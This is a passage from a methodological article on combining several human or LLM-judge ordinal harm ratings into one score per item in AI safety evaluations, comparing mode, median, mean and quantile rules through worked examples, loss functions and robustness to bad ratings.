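# Mode, median or mean: combining ordinal harm ratings into one score per item

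## The ratings to be combined and the three rules

Safety evaluations of AI systems run a model on a set of items, such as requests for dangerous instructions, and record how much harm each output could do. A single rating of harm is unreliable because people disagree about harm, and so do the language models that evaluators now often use as raters. Many evaluators therefore collect several ratings of the same output and combine them into one score using an aggregation rule. Three simple rules are widely used: the mode (the most common rating), the median (the middle rating) and the mean (the average). These rules can produce different scores from the same ratings, so the choice of rule can determine whether an output counts as harmful.

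A rater is either a person or a judge model, which is a language model instructed to rate another model's output. A panel is the set of ratings of one item that an evaluator wants to combine.

### Where several ratings of one item come from

Human panels range from a handful of people to a hundred. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, recruited five people to rate responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 ratings of 5,808 responses, or about 16 per response in the first phase of their study and 12 in the second. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated all 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

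A panel of judge models costs less and can cover far more outputs. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models score AI answers to medical questions, each without seeing the others' scores. The models differed consistently in how they scored. Gemma3-27B, for example, gave social harm scores about twice the panel's average. Ministral-14B, another of the judges, had also written the answers, so the panel was not fully independent of the model being tested.

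An evaluator with only one judge model can run it several times and combine the ratings, which may differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes a study that ran each of two small judge models three times per response and took the mean of the three scores. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety in multi-turn conversations, reports very little variation when its judge was run three times on identical outputs. This consistency is limited reassurance, because runs of one judge share whatever bias the judge has, and no aggregation rule can remove an error present in every rating.

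Even a single run can supply more than one rating, because a judge model assigns a probability to each score it could print before it prints one. Most evaluators use only the printed score, which is the mode of those probabilities if the judge always prints its most likely option. The alternative is to multiply each score by its probability and add up the results, which gives the mean. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two on datasets where the judge had to pick the response that people preferred, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. One reason is that the mode often gave both responses the same score. Picking the better of two responses rewards fine distinctions, though, so the advantage may not carry over to deciding whether one response is harmful. The probabilities also come from a single judge,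 so they have the same weakness as repeated runs.

### Severity ratings, harm labels and summaries across items

Ford and colleagues used a fairly typical five-point severity scale. It runs from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", with the top point reserved for severe and possibly irreversible damage. The scale is ordinal, meaning that its points have a clear order but the distances between them are unknown. For example, the step from no harm to negligible harm may not equal the step from lasting harm to irreversible harm. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on the analysis of ordinal data in human-computer interaction research, warns that numbering the categories often leads people to read them as measurements.

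Labels for the type of harm have no order. If three raters answer "fraud", "fraud" and "privacy", there is no median or mean, and as *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out, the mode is the only one of the three rules that still has a meaning. Sometimes even the mode is a poor fit, because one output can do several kinds of harm. In *AEGIS2.0*, a dataset for training content filters, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of three judge models whether each output was safe and what types of harm it involved. They settled the first question by majority vote, but for the second they kept every category that any judge had named. The rest of this discussion concerns ordered severity ratings, where all three rules can at least be calculated.

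Combining the ratings of one item is also a different step from summarising across items, though the same word can describe either. In their medical evaluation, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa first took the median of the five judges' scores for each answer on each of seven kinds of harm, such as privacy or economic harm. They classed an answer as critical if any of its seven medians reached 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then summarised across items, finding that 121 of the 902 answers to questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, were critical (13.4%). A harmful rate is a summary of this kind, the share of items whose single score reaches a chosen severity threshold.

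Evaluation software also separates the steps. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has "reducers" for repeated scores of one item and "metrics" for the whole set of items. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, the default reducer is the mean. EleutherAI's *scoring and metrics* lists a different default, "take_first", for the research group's evaluation harness. It uses the first repeat's score and ignores the others, so a user who runs five repeats without changing that setting still gets a score based on one rating per item.

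### The rules on six items

A panel's n ratings, in ascending order, are r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ. The definitions of mode, median and mean below follow Dietrich and List's *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026). Strict majority is related to the mode but more demanding, and UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* distinguishes the two.

- The mode, or plurality, is the rating that the largest number of raters gave, whether or not they make up more than half of the panel. Two or more ratings can tie.
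- A strict majority is a rating that more than half of the panel gave. Some panels have none, and the rule then returns no score.
- The median of a panel of odd size is the rating in the middle position, (n + 1)/2. A panel of even size has two middle ratings, the lower median and the upper median, and the evaluator needs a convention for choosing between them or combining them.
- The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by their number, (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n.

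The table applies the rules to six invented items. Five raters score each item from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm), and an item counts as harmful if its combined score is 4 or above.

| Item | Ratings | Mode | Strict majority | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| B | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | none | 3 | 2.8 |
| C | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| D | 1, 1, 4, 5, 5 | 1 and 5 tie | none | 4 | 3.2 |
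| E | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3 and 5 tie | none | 4 | 4.0 |
| F | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 |

Only A and F are easy cases, because every rule puts A below the threshold and F above it. The lone 5 in A raises its mean from 1 to 1.8 but leaves the mode and median at 1. Item B has a mode of 1 because two raters happened to choose it, although the other three all saw moderate harm or worse. C and D have the same median and mean, but the raters of C nearly agree, while the raters of D are split between the two ends of the scale.

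The harmful rate for the same thirty ratings ranges from 33% to 67%, depending on the rule. With the median, four of the six items are harmful (C, D, E and F). With the mean, two are (E and F). The mode gives two to four, depending on how the evaluator breaks the ties in D and E. Strict majority marks C and F as harmful and A as harmless, and leaves the other three without a score.

On a scale from 1 to 5 with the cut at 4, switching from the median to the mean can only lower the harmful rate or leave it unchanged. If the median of five ratings is 3 or lower, at least three of them are 3 or lower, so the mean is at most (3 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 5)/5 = 3.8. An item with a mean of 4 or more therefore has a median of 4 or more, but C and D show that the reverse does not hold.

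The rules also require different kinds of scale. Dietrich and List explain that the mode requires only a set of options, the median requires the options to have an order, and the mean requires a scale on which arithmetic makes sense. The six items show why the mean's requirement matters. Suppose the evaluator decides that extreme harm is much worse than the category below it and numbers the top category 10 instead of 5. No rater has changed their mind, but the mean of B rises from 2.8 to 3.8 while the mean of C stays at 3.2, so B goes from being the milder item to the more severe one. The medians of B and C remain 3 and 4.

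Averaging treats categories as equally spaced, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee. In theory, this is a nearly decisive objection to averaging. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowd workers' ratings of how truthful statements are, calls the median the orthodox and correct choice for ordinal scales, but observes that the mean has proved more useful in many practical cases. It says that a reasonable scale has roughly equal distances between categories. The closer a scale comes to that, the weaker the objection. It is doubtful that harm scales come close when the top category includes irreversible damage.

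All three rules give the same score when raters are unanimous, so the choice of rule matters only when they disagree. In *PluriHarms*, ratings vary most for prompts at intermediate to high levels of harm, roughly 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is where a severity threshold is likely to be set.

### What evaluators have chosen, and why

For their 2024 benchmark StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five raters score each response from 1 (least jailbroken) to 5 (fully jailbroken) and took the median "to reduce noise". The choice mattered because these 1,361 medians became the ground truth for testing automated evaluators. Taking the median does reduce noise, but so does taking the mean, so the stated reason does not explain why they chose one over the other.

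Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa chose the median so that no single model's bias would dominate the score. This is a reason to prefer it to the mean on a panel that includes a judge as severe as Gemma3-27B. Their reason amounts to a claim about the median's breakdown point, the share of bad ratings needed to ruin its result.

For Aegis2.0, Ghosh and colleagues collected at least three human annotations per item and took a majority vote on whether the conversation was safe or unsafe. They give no reason for this rule, but it needs less justification with two options, because the mode, the strict majority and the median always coincide when an odd number of raters choose between two ordered values. How to count a third option, "needs caution", mattered more. Annotators could pick it for ambiguous cases, and Ghosh and colleagues counted it as safe in all the experiments they report, though they acknowledge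 that a more defensive filter could count it as unsafe.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which describes a method for restoring safety to models after further training, does give a reason for majority voting. Its three judge models make a discrete decision about whether a response refuses or complies, which the paper contrasts with a graded rating of harmfulness. By that reasoning, a majority vote on a five-point severity scale would need a separate justification.

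*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes in stories by 23 language models, uses more than one rule on the same ratings. The researchers asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether associations in the stories, such as one between low income and illiteracy, reinforce a harmful stereotype. People answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and each association received about eight ratings. The researchers took the median of each association's ratings and did the same with three runs of each judge model. They counted an association as harmful if the human median was 4 or higher. A second question asked whether the pattern is common in real life, with the options "yes", "no" and "I don't know", and they combined those answers by majority vote. They used means only to compare people with models and to rank the associations.

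They do not explain why they preferred the median to the mean for the harm decision. They do defend the threshold, which they call "deliberately conservative" because it requires broad agreement and so undercounts harms. It is conservative compared with a rule that counts an association as harmful when any one rater objects, but lenient compared with a cut-off at a mean of 4. Of the 50 harmful associations they list with the highest human means, 24 have a mean below 4. One of these is the link between non-binary characters and creative professions, which appeared in the stories of all 23 models and has a median of 4 and a mean of 3.88. A cut-off at a mean of 4 would have removed all 24 from the harmful group, along with every association ranked below them.

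For their main comparison of models, Ford and colleagues fitted a statistical model for ordered categories to all 82,256 ratings at once, so they did not have to choose among the three rules. They adjusted for how severe each rater tended to be and how provocative each prompt was. This method keeps the order of the scale without assuming equal distances between categories, and it uses the individual ratings instead of a summary of them. It suits a comparison of how harmful eight models are overall, but an evaluator who has to label each output as harmful or not still needs a rule for combining that output's ratings.

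## Deciding what the single score should mean

One score cannot match five ratings that disagree, so every aggregation rule makes errors. An evaluator can choose a rule by deciding how heavily to penalize errors of different sizes. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general result for forecasters who must reduce a range of possible outcomes to a single number. The mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error, the median if it grows in proportion to the error, and the mode if every error gets the same penalty.

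For harm ratings, the panel's ratings stand in for the range of possible outcomes. If three of five raters give an item a 4, the calculation treats 4 as having a 60% chance of being the right severity. Five ratings are too few to estimate a probability reliably, and the assumption fails if the raters share a bias. It is safer to read the result as the score that best represents this panel's ratings.

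### Three costs of error

Item B has the ratings 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The table gives the total loss for each score an evaluator could assign it.

| Score for item B | Ratings it fails to match | Sum of absolute differences | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 37 |

A score of 1, the mode, gives the fewest mismatches with the ratings. A score of 3, the median, gives the smallest sum of absolute differences. Among whole numbers, 3 also gives the smallest sum of squared differences, but the mean, 2.8, gives the lowest sum overall, 12.8.

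For any panel, the number of mismatches with a score is the panel size minus the number of raters who gave that score, so the most common rating always has the fewest mismatches.

The median minimises the total distance between the score and the ratings. Raising the score slightly moves it away from every rating at or below it and towards every rating above it, by the same amount. The total distance therefore falls as long as more ratings lie above the score than at or below it. In item B, it falls until the score reaches 3 and then rises. In a panel of even size, every point between the two middle ratings gives the same total distance.

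For the mean r̄ of a panel of n ratings, the sum of squares splits into two parts:

Σ(s − rᵢ)² = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² + n(s − r̄)²

The first part does not depend on the score s, and the second is zero only when s equals the mean. For item B the total is 12.8 + 5(s − 2.8)², which is 13 when s is 3, as in the table.

Squaring penalizes a four-step error sixteen times as much as a one-step error. An evaluator might well think that large errors about harm are disproportionately bad, which is a respectable reason to use the mean. But the penalty is the same in both directions, so rating a harmless output as extremely harmful counts as much as the reverse.

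The mode has the opposite problem. It ignores how far apart two ratings are and even which of them is higher. Suppose a panel gives 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, so the mode is 3. One rater then moves from 3 to 4, and another from 3 to 5. The ratings now match item B's, and the mode is 1. The score has dropped by two steps even though two raters became more worried and none became less worried. Neither the median nor the mean can fall when ratings only rise.

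Some more elaborate methods also discard the order of the rating levels, because they treat each level as a separate class. *AGORA* (2026) describes a method for combining judge models of differing reliability and compares it with three established algorithms for crowdsourced labels that have this limitation: Dawid–Skene, MACE and GLAD.

Because the mode ignores order, it also works for unordered labels such as "fraud" and "privacy". You can't subtract one of these labels from another, but you can tell whether they are the same, which is all that counting mismatches requires.

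How errors are penalized also affects how judge models produce a rating. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) applies the same three results to the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers. The most probable answer is the best choice if only exact matches count, but not if the size of the error matters. *TRACT* (2025), a method for training judge models, starts from the same observation and uses the probability-weighted mean as the score. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues found the mean more accurate than the mode in most of their comparisons.

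An evaluator who tests aggregation rules against trusted labels should therefore check which rule the test favours. Counting exact agreement with human labels favours the mode, absolute error favours the median, and squared error favours the mean. Gneiting shows how misleading a mismatch can be with a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew how the prices arose and always gave their true expected value, while another always gave 0.05. The informed forecaster had a much lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the constant guess had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the informed forecaster was reporting means rather than medians.

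### When understating harm costs more

All three loss functions so far treat understating and overstating harm as equally bad, but safety evaluators often consider one worse than the other. If a false alarm takes someone ten minutes to review and a missed harm reaches the public, the two errors should not have the same weight.

Suppose that understating a rating by one step is c times as bad as overstating it by one step. Raising the score by one step then reduces the total penalty by c for each rating above the score and increases it by 1 for each rating at or below it. If k of the n ratings are at or below the score, raising it reduces the total penalty as long as c(n − k) > k, or equivalently k/n < c/(1 + c). The best score is therefore the lowest rating that has at least a share c/(1 + c) of the panel at or below it, which statisticians call the c/(1 + c) quantile.

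When c = 1, the share is one half and the rule is the median. When c = 3, the share is three quarters, so the rule is the 75th percentile, which is the fourth-lowest rating in a panel of five. The six items then score 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, so five of them count as harmful and the harmful rate is 83%, compared with 67% for the median. Item B accounts for the change. Its median is 3, but two of its five raters gave it a 4 or a 5, which is enough for it to count as harmful when c = 3.

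Item A's score does not change, because four of its five raters saw no harm. Its single 5 would decide the score only if c were above 4, and with five raters the rule would then always take the highest rating.

The rule is even simpler if the score is only used to decide whether an item is harmful. An item reaches the threshold when more than 1/(1 + c) of its raters rate it at or above that level. For the median of an odd-sized panel, that means more than half of the raters, and for c = 3 it means more than a quarter. This version is easier to explain to people outside the evaluation than a percentile.

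The steps of the scale also don't have to be equal. Gneiting gives the full family of penalties for which a quantile is the best answer, including penalties that weight some steps much more heavily than others. For example, the move from 4 to 5 can matter ten times as much as the move from 1 to 2. The quantile stays the same as long as the penalty for understating is c times the penalty for overstating at every step.

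Choosing c is difficult because it requires a judgement about consequences that can't be derived from ratings. Using the median also makes that judgement, because it sets c to 1. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa took medians of scores for medical advice, where a missed harm is presumably worse than a false alarm. They added caution elsewhere by classing an answer as critical if any one of seven kinds of harm reached the threshold. But a low threshold is a different kind of caution from a high quantile, because the threshold sets how severe a harm must be to count and the quantile sets how many raters must see it.

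### What survives renumbering the scale

Renumbering the top category swapped the order of items B and C under the mean, so it helps to know which results depend on the numbering. Suppose one panel of three raters gives its item 3, 3 and 3, and another gives its item 2, 2 and 4. The means are 3 and 2.67, so the first panel's item appears more harmful. If the same five categories, in the same order, are numbered 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20, the first panel's mean is still 3. The second panel's ratings become 2, 2 and 8, with a mean of 4, so its item now appears more harmful.

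The medians are still 3 and 2, and the modes don't change either. They correspond to the same two categories in both numberings.

Renumbering the categories can change the harmful rate as well as the ranking. With the new numbers, the threshold category is numbered 8 instead of 4, and the mean of item D is (1 + 1 + 8 + 20 + 20)/5 = 10. D was below the threshold and is now above it, so the harmful rate under the mean rises from 33% to 50%.

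Many comparisons are safe, though. If both panels' ratings are sorted in ascending order and one panel's rating is at least as high as the other's in every position, no renumbering of the scale that keeps its order can give that panel the lower mean. Item E (3, 3, 4, 5, 5) passes this check against item C (2, 2, 4, 4, 4). Of the fifteen pairs among the six items, twelve pass. The other three pair C with A, B or D, which all contain lower ratings than C as well as a higher one.

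The median is sure to pick out the same category under any ordered numbering only if it is one of the ratings. When a panel has an even number of ratings, many programs average the middle two, and that average depends on the numbering, as any mean does. On a scale numbered 1 to 5, the panel 1, 1, 4, 4 has an averaged median of 2.5, which is below the median of 3 for the panel 3, 3, 3, 3. If the same five categories are numbered 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20, the first panel's averaged median becomes 4.5, which is above the second panel's 3. The lower median and the upper median, which are the lower and higher of the two middle ratings, do not have this problem.

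In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of automated judges, four judges split evenly on 7.4% to 22.9% of the cases, depending on the dataset, and so had no unique median. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of language models in legal consultations, takes the median of three judges' scores but switches to the mean of two when it excludes a judge from the same company as the model under test. With two judges, the averaged median equals the mean, so these scores, unlike those from full panels, depend on the numbers assigned to the rating levels.

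*Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) contains a theorem about rules that pass the renumbering test, treat all raters alike and never lower the score when a rating goes up. The only rules that meet all three conditions are those that sort the ratings and pick a fixed position, such as the lowest, the third or the highest. Unequal costs lead to the same rules, since each value of c picks out a position. The mode passes the renumbering test but can lower the score when a rating goes up, as it did for the panel that turned into item B.

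### The dispute over averaging ordinal ratings

The renumbering test comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) was a response to a committee of British scientists that had failed in seven years to agree on whether sensations can be measured. Stevens proposed sorting scales by the changes they can undergo without losing information, and allowing only the statistics that still hold after those changes. His requirements for using the mode, median and mean are essentially the same as Dietrich and List's.

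Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal ratings than his reputation suggests. He acknowledged that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, that averaging them often led to fruitful results, and that outlawing the practice would probably do no good. He warned that such means are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal. He was stricter about interpolating between categories, and that objection also rules out averaging the two middle ratings to get a median.

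Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, is the most famous reply, a story about a retired professor whose machine sells numbers for football shirts. The first-year students complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low. The professor insists that nobody can average shirt numbers because they are only names, but a statistician averages them anyway. The machine's whole stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the students' numbers have a mean of 50.3. That gap is ten times what chance would typically produce, so somebody has probably tampered with the machine. The statistician defends the calculation by saying that "the numbers don't remember where they came from".

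The statistician is right, but the story proves less than it seems to. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, point out that the test is about the machine's bias towards low numbers, not about the players, for whom the numbers are only names. They argue that this bias is measured on a scale with equal intervals, so on their reading the story is consistent with Stevens's rule.

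The same distinction applies to harm ratings. An evaluator can safely average the ratings to check whether a judge model gives higher numbers this month than last month, because that question is about the numbers themselves. But if the evaluator wants to know whether B is more harmful than C, the numbers stand for harm, so the spacing between them matters.

In *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, Norman (2010) defends averaging on practical grounds, in response to reviewers who rejected standard tests on ordinal data. He argues that these tests need the group means to follow a bell curve, which they roughly do with more than five or ten people per group, however the individual answers are distributed. In one simulation he cites, 20 tests should each have given a false alarm 5% of the time, and 17 of them did so between 4% and 7% of the time. He concludes that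 researchers can use such methods on ordinal data "with no fear" of reaching the wrong conclusion.

Norman's evidence is about comparing groups and calculating correlations, not scoring one item from five ratings. He also concedes that conclusions about the numbers do not strictly extend to the underlying characteristic, which for an evaluator is the harm itself. He reports another argument, that a sum over many different questions behaves like an equal-interval scale even if each question does not, but this does not apply to a panel's ratings because they are several answers to one question.

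Liddell and Kruschke (2018), by contrast, show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that treating ordinal ratings as if the intervals were equal can produce false alarms, missed effects and even inversions, where the group with the lower true average gets the higher mean rating. They surveyed every article that mentioned Likert scales in three leading psychology journals, and all of those that analysed ordinal data had treated it this way. Averaging several ordinal measurements does not fix the problem.

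The mean can rank two items in the wrong order even when the categories are equally spaced. Suppose each rater forms an impression of an item's severity and reports the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Impressions of the first item centre on 4.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and impressions of the second centre on 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The second item is more severe on average, but its raters disagree more, and the scale records any impression above 5 as a 5 while leaving room for low ones. In a large panel, the first item gets a mean rating of 4.38 and the second only 4.23. The medians are 4 and 5, which is the right order. If impressions are spread symmetrically around their centre and raters divide the scale in the same way, the median of a large panel cannot reverse the order of two items, though it can give both the same score.

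An earlier version of Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) recounts a proof by Bond and Lang that some renumbering of an ordinal scale can reverse virtually any finding from it. The 2026 version has the best evidence so far on how often this matters in practice. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how people actually use response scales and found the spacing only mildly unequal. They then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers. The direction of an effect and its statistical significance mostly survived renumbering, but the relative sizes of effects did not.

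This evidence suggests that a mean will usually put a clearly harmful item above a clearly harmless one, but that it is much less trustworthy for claims such as "twice as harmful" or for items near a threshold. The evidence comes from surveys used in economics, whose scales may be more evenly spaced than harm scales. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) recommends checking whether an analysis's assumptions are plausible instead of consulting Stevens's list of permitted statistics. For harm scales, the assumption to check is that the rating levels are equally spaced.

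The mean is clearly right in one situation, when an evaluator can defend the numbers as amounts of damage, because it then estimates expected damage. For example, if the top category's number is twenty times the bottom one's, an item in the top category must do twenty times the damage. Evaluators can rarely justify the numbers 1 to 5 in this way.

### Modelling the scale instead of averaging it

Liddell and Kruschke recommend a third way, the ordered-probit model, which estimates the spacing from the data. It assumes that every rating starts as an impression on a continuous scale, which is cut into categories by thresholds that can be any distance apart. In an example from *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019), impressions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second category runs from −1 to 1, so 68% of the ratings should fall in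 that category. Fitting the model reverses this calculation, using the observed share of ratings in each category to estimate the thresholds and the position of each item.

Forensic scientists already use ordinal ratings to estimate a single item's position on a continuous scale. In *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, many examiners judge the same pair of bullets on an ordered scale that runs up to "identification". The paper rejects averaging their answers because the scale is ordinal, and instead estimates each pair's position on a continuous scale of support for a common source. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* does the same for pairs of faces.

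Similar models are now appearing in AI evaluation, including the one that Ford and colleagues fitted to their ratings. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, in which the probability that a rater gives score k is proportional to

exp[(θ − δ − α − τ₁) + … + (θ − δ − α − τₖ)]

Here θ is the ability of the model under test, δ the difficulty of the item, α the severity of the rater, and each τ a threshold between neighbouring scores. The severity term stops a model from ranking higher just because it had a lenient rater. According to the paper, averaging ordinal scores causes inversions that more data cannot fix. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a related model to predict human ratings from an LLM judge's ratings when humans and the judge use the scale differently.

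In principle, these models are the best answer to the dispute, but they need more data than a typical panel provides. Five ratings are too few to estimate an item's four thresholds, so the evaluator has to assume that all items share the same thresholds and fit the items together. If every rater puts an item in the top category, the ratings don't show how far above the last threshold it lies. The resulting score is also a position on an invented scale, which the evaluator must convert back to the original categories before anyone can compare it with "severe harm".

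### From one item to the whole set

For evaluators who need only an average over all items, the mean has a convenient property that the mode and median lack. If every item has the same number of ratings, the average of the item means equals the average of all the ratings, because every rating has the same weight. The means of the six items average 3.23, and so do the thirty individual ratings (97/30).

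When items have different numbers of ratings, the average of the item means can differ from the average of all ratings. If item A had twenty ratings in the same proportions, sixteen 1s and four 5s, its mean would still be 1.8 and the average of the item means would still be 3.23. But the average of all 45 ratings would be 2.76, because almost half of them would be for the mildest item. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how judge models differ, reports agreement between judges of 0.892 if each item counts equally and 0.907 if each comparison does, since some items have more comparisons than others. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator has to decide whether items or ratings should count equally.

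With medians and modes, the two calculations can differ even when panels are the same size. The medians of the six items average 3.33, while the median of all thirty ratings is 4. The modes of the six items average from 2.33 to 3.33, depending on how the ties in D and E are broken, while the mode of all thirty ratings is 4.

A median or a mode drops the minority's ratings on each item, before they can add up across items. If two of three raters call every output harmful, the median marks every output as harmful, and if only one does, it marks none, although a third of the ratings disagree with the result in both cases. *DLawBench* analyzed 168,383 sets of three judges' scores from its own results and found that replacing the median with the mean would have changed its two headline measures by about 0.04 on average. The benchmark keeps the median because its judges decide whether a response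 meets a specific requirement, and a mean score of 0.67 matches no judge's verdict.

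## Working out how far a few bad ratings can move the score

Finding the score that best fits a panel's ratings only makes sense if the ratings reflect what the raters think, and some do not. An annotator may click the wrong box, a judge model may misread its instructions, or the evaluator's software may fail to parse a judge's answer and record a zero. Evaluators often choose the median or the mode to protect against such errors, on the grounds that both are "robust to outliers". This is mostly true of the median, but for the mode it depends on how the rest of the panel voted. A rule that ignores a mistaken 5 also has the drawback of ignoring a correct one.

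### Adapting the breakdown point to a rating scale

Statisticians usually measure robustness with the breakdown point. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, define it as the smallest share of the n observations that, when replaced with arbitrary values, can move the result infinitely far. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, because a single value, if extreme enough, can move it any distance. The median's is about one half. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the exact figure as (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. Breaking the median takes three bad values whether there are five observations or six, so a sixth rater adds no protection of this kind.

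Bad ratings can't push a score to infinity on a harm scale from 1 to 5, so no rule for combining ratings ever breaks down in that sense. A guarantee against breakdown can therefore look stronger than it is. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) proves that the generalized median, the object with the smallest total distance to the data, has a breakdown point of at least one half in any space with a proper measure of distance, including discrete spaces. The theorem also covers the mode, because the generalized median is the mode when any two different ratings count as equally far apart. But under that measure no two results can be more than one unit apart, so the guarantee would hold even if every rating were corrupt.

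One fix, from the *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, is to replace infinity with the largest distance the space allows. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) mentions a similar fix, which counts a result as broken once it reaches the boundary. The table applies both to five raters who all gave a 1, as their ratings change to 5 one at a time.

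| Ratings changed | Panel | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |

The median and the mode reach the far end of the scale after three of the five ratings change, while the mean reaches it only after all five change. The repaired breakdown point is therefore 3/5 for the median and 1 for the mean, which reverses their usual ranking. This ranking is a poor guide for an evaluator because the mean starts moving with the first change.

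It is more useful to ask how far the score can move after one bad rating, after two, and so on. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) does this for rankings, which, like ratings on a fixed scale, can only be a limited distance apart, and calls the result a breakdown function. In one of its examples, corrupting less than 5% of the data is enough to reverse more than half of the pairwise orderings in the median ranking. The median ranking is easy to move when the data show almost no preference between the items and hard to move when nearly all the data agree. Similarly, it takes three bad ratings to move the median harm rating of a unanimous panel of five, but only one if the panel is split 1, 1, 1, 5, 5.

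### Bounds for the three rules

Changing one rating from x to y moves the mean of n ratings by (y − x)/n. On a scale from 1 to K, one rating can change by at most K − 1, so m bad ratings can move the mean by at most m(K − 1)/n. With five raters and a five-point scale, that is 0.8 per bad rating. The bound doesn't depend on the other ratings, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows.

If fewer than half of an item's ratings are bad, the median stays within the range of the sound ones. At least half of the ratings are at or above the median, so at least one of those must be sound, and the same is true of the ratings at or below it. The mean can fall outside that range. If the 5 in item A is a mistake, the four sound ratings are all 1, but the mean is 1.8.

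Bad ratings can still move the median within the range of the sound ratings. In a panel of odd size, m bad ratings can move it up or down by as many as m places in the sorted list. For item B (1, 1, 3, 4, 5), one bad rating can therefore move the median from the third place to the second or fourth, changing it from 3 to 1 or 4. The size of the change depends on the gaps between neighbouring ratings, so the median barely moves when the middle ratings agree but can jump when there is a gap between them.

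Rules that pick a higher position in the list give up some of this protection against bad high ratings. An evaluator who considers understating harm three times as bad as overstating it takes the fourth-lowest of five ratings. Two bad 5s are then enough to produce a score of 5 whatever the other three raters said, while forcing the score down to 1 takes four bad 1s. Such an evaluator presumably wants this asymmetry, but it makes the score easier to inflate.

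The number of changed ratings needed to move the mode depends on how far the most common rating leads the runner-up. Suppose the leader has a votes and the runner-up has b. Moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the runner-up wins outright after ⌊(a − b)/2⌋ + 1 changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. When a − b is even, one change fewer produces a tie. This number doesn't depend on the distance between the two ratings, so when the mode changes, it can jump from one end of the scale to the other.

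The next table shows what happens to item B, and to a more polarized panel, when one rater's 1 becomes a 5.

| Panel | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item B: 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| After the change: 1, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 5 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Polarized: 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| After the change: 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 |

In item B, the mode moves from one end of the scale to the other, while the median moves one point and the mean moves 0.8. In the polarized panel, the median is no more stable than the mode, but the mean again moves 0.8, making it the most stable of the three.

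### How many bad ratings change the verdict

An evaluator who reports a harmful rate cares more about whether a score crosses the threshold than how far it moves. The numbers below are the fewest changed ratings that reverse the verdict on each of the six items at a threshold of 4.

| Item | Ratings | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
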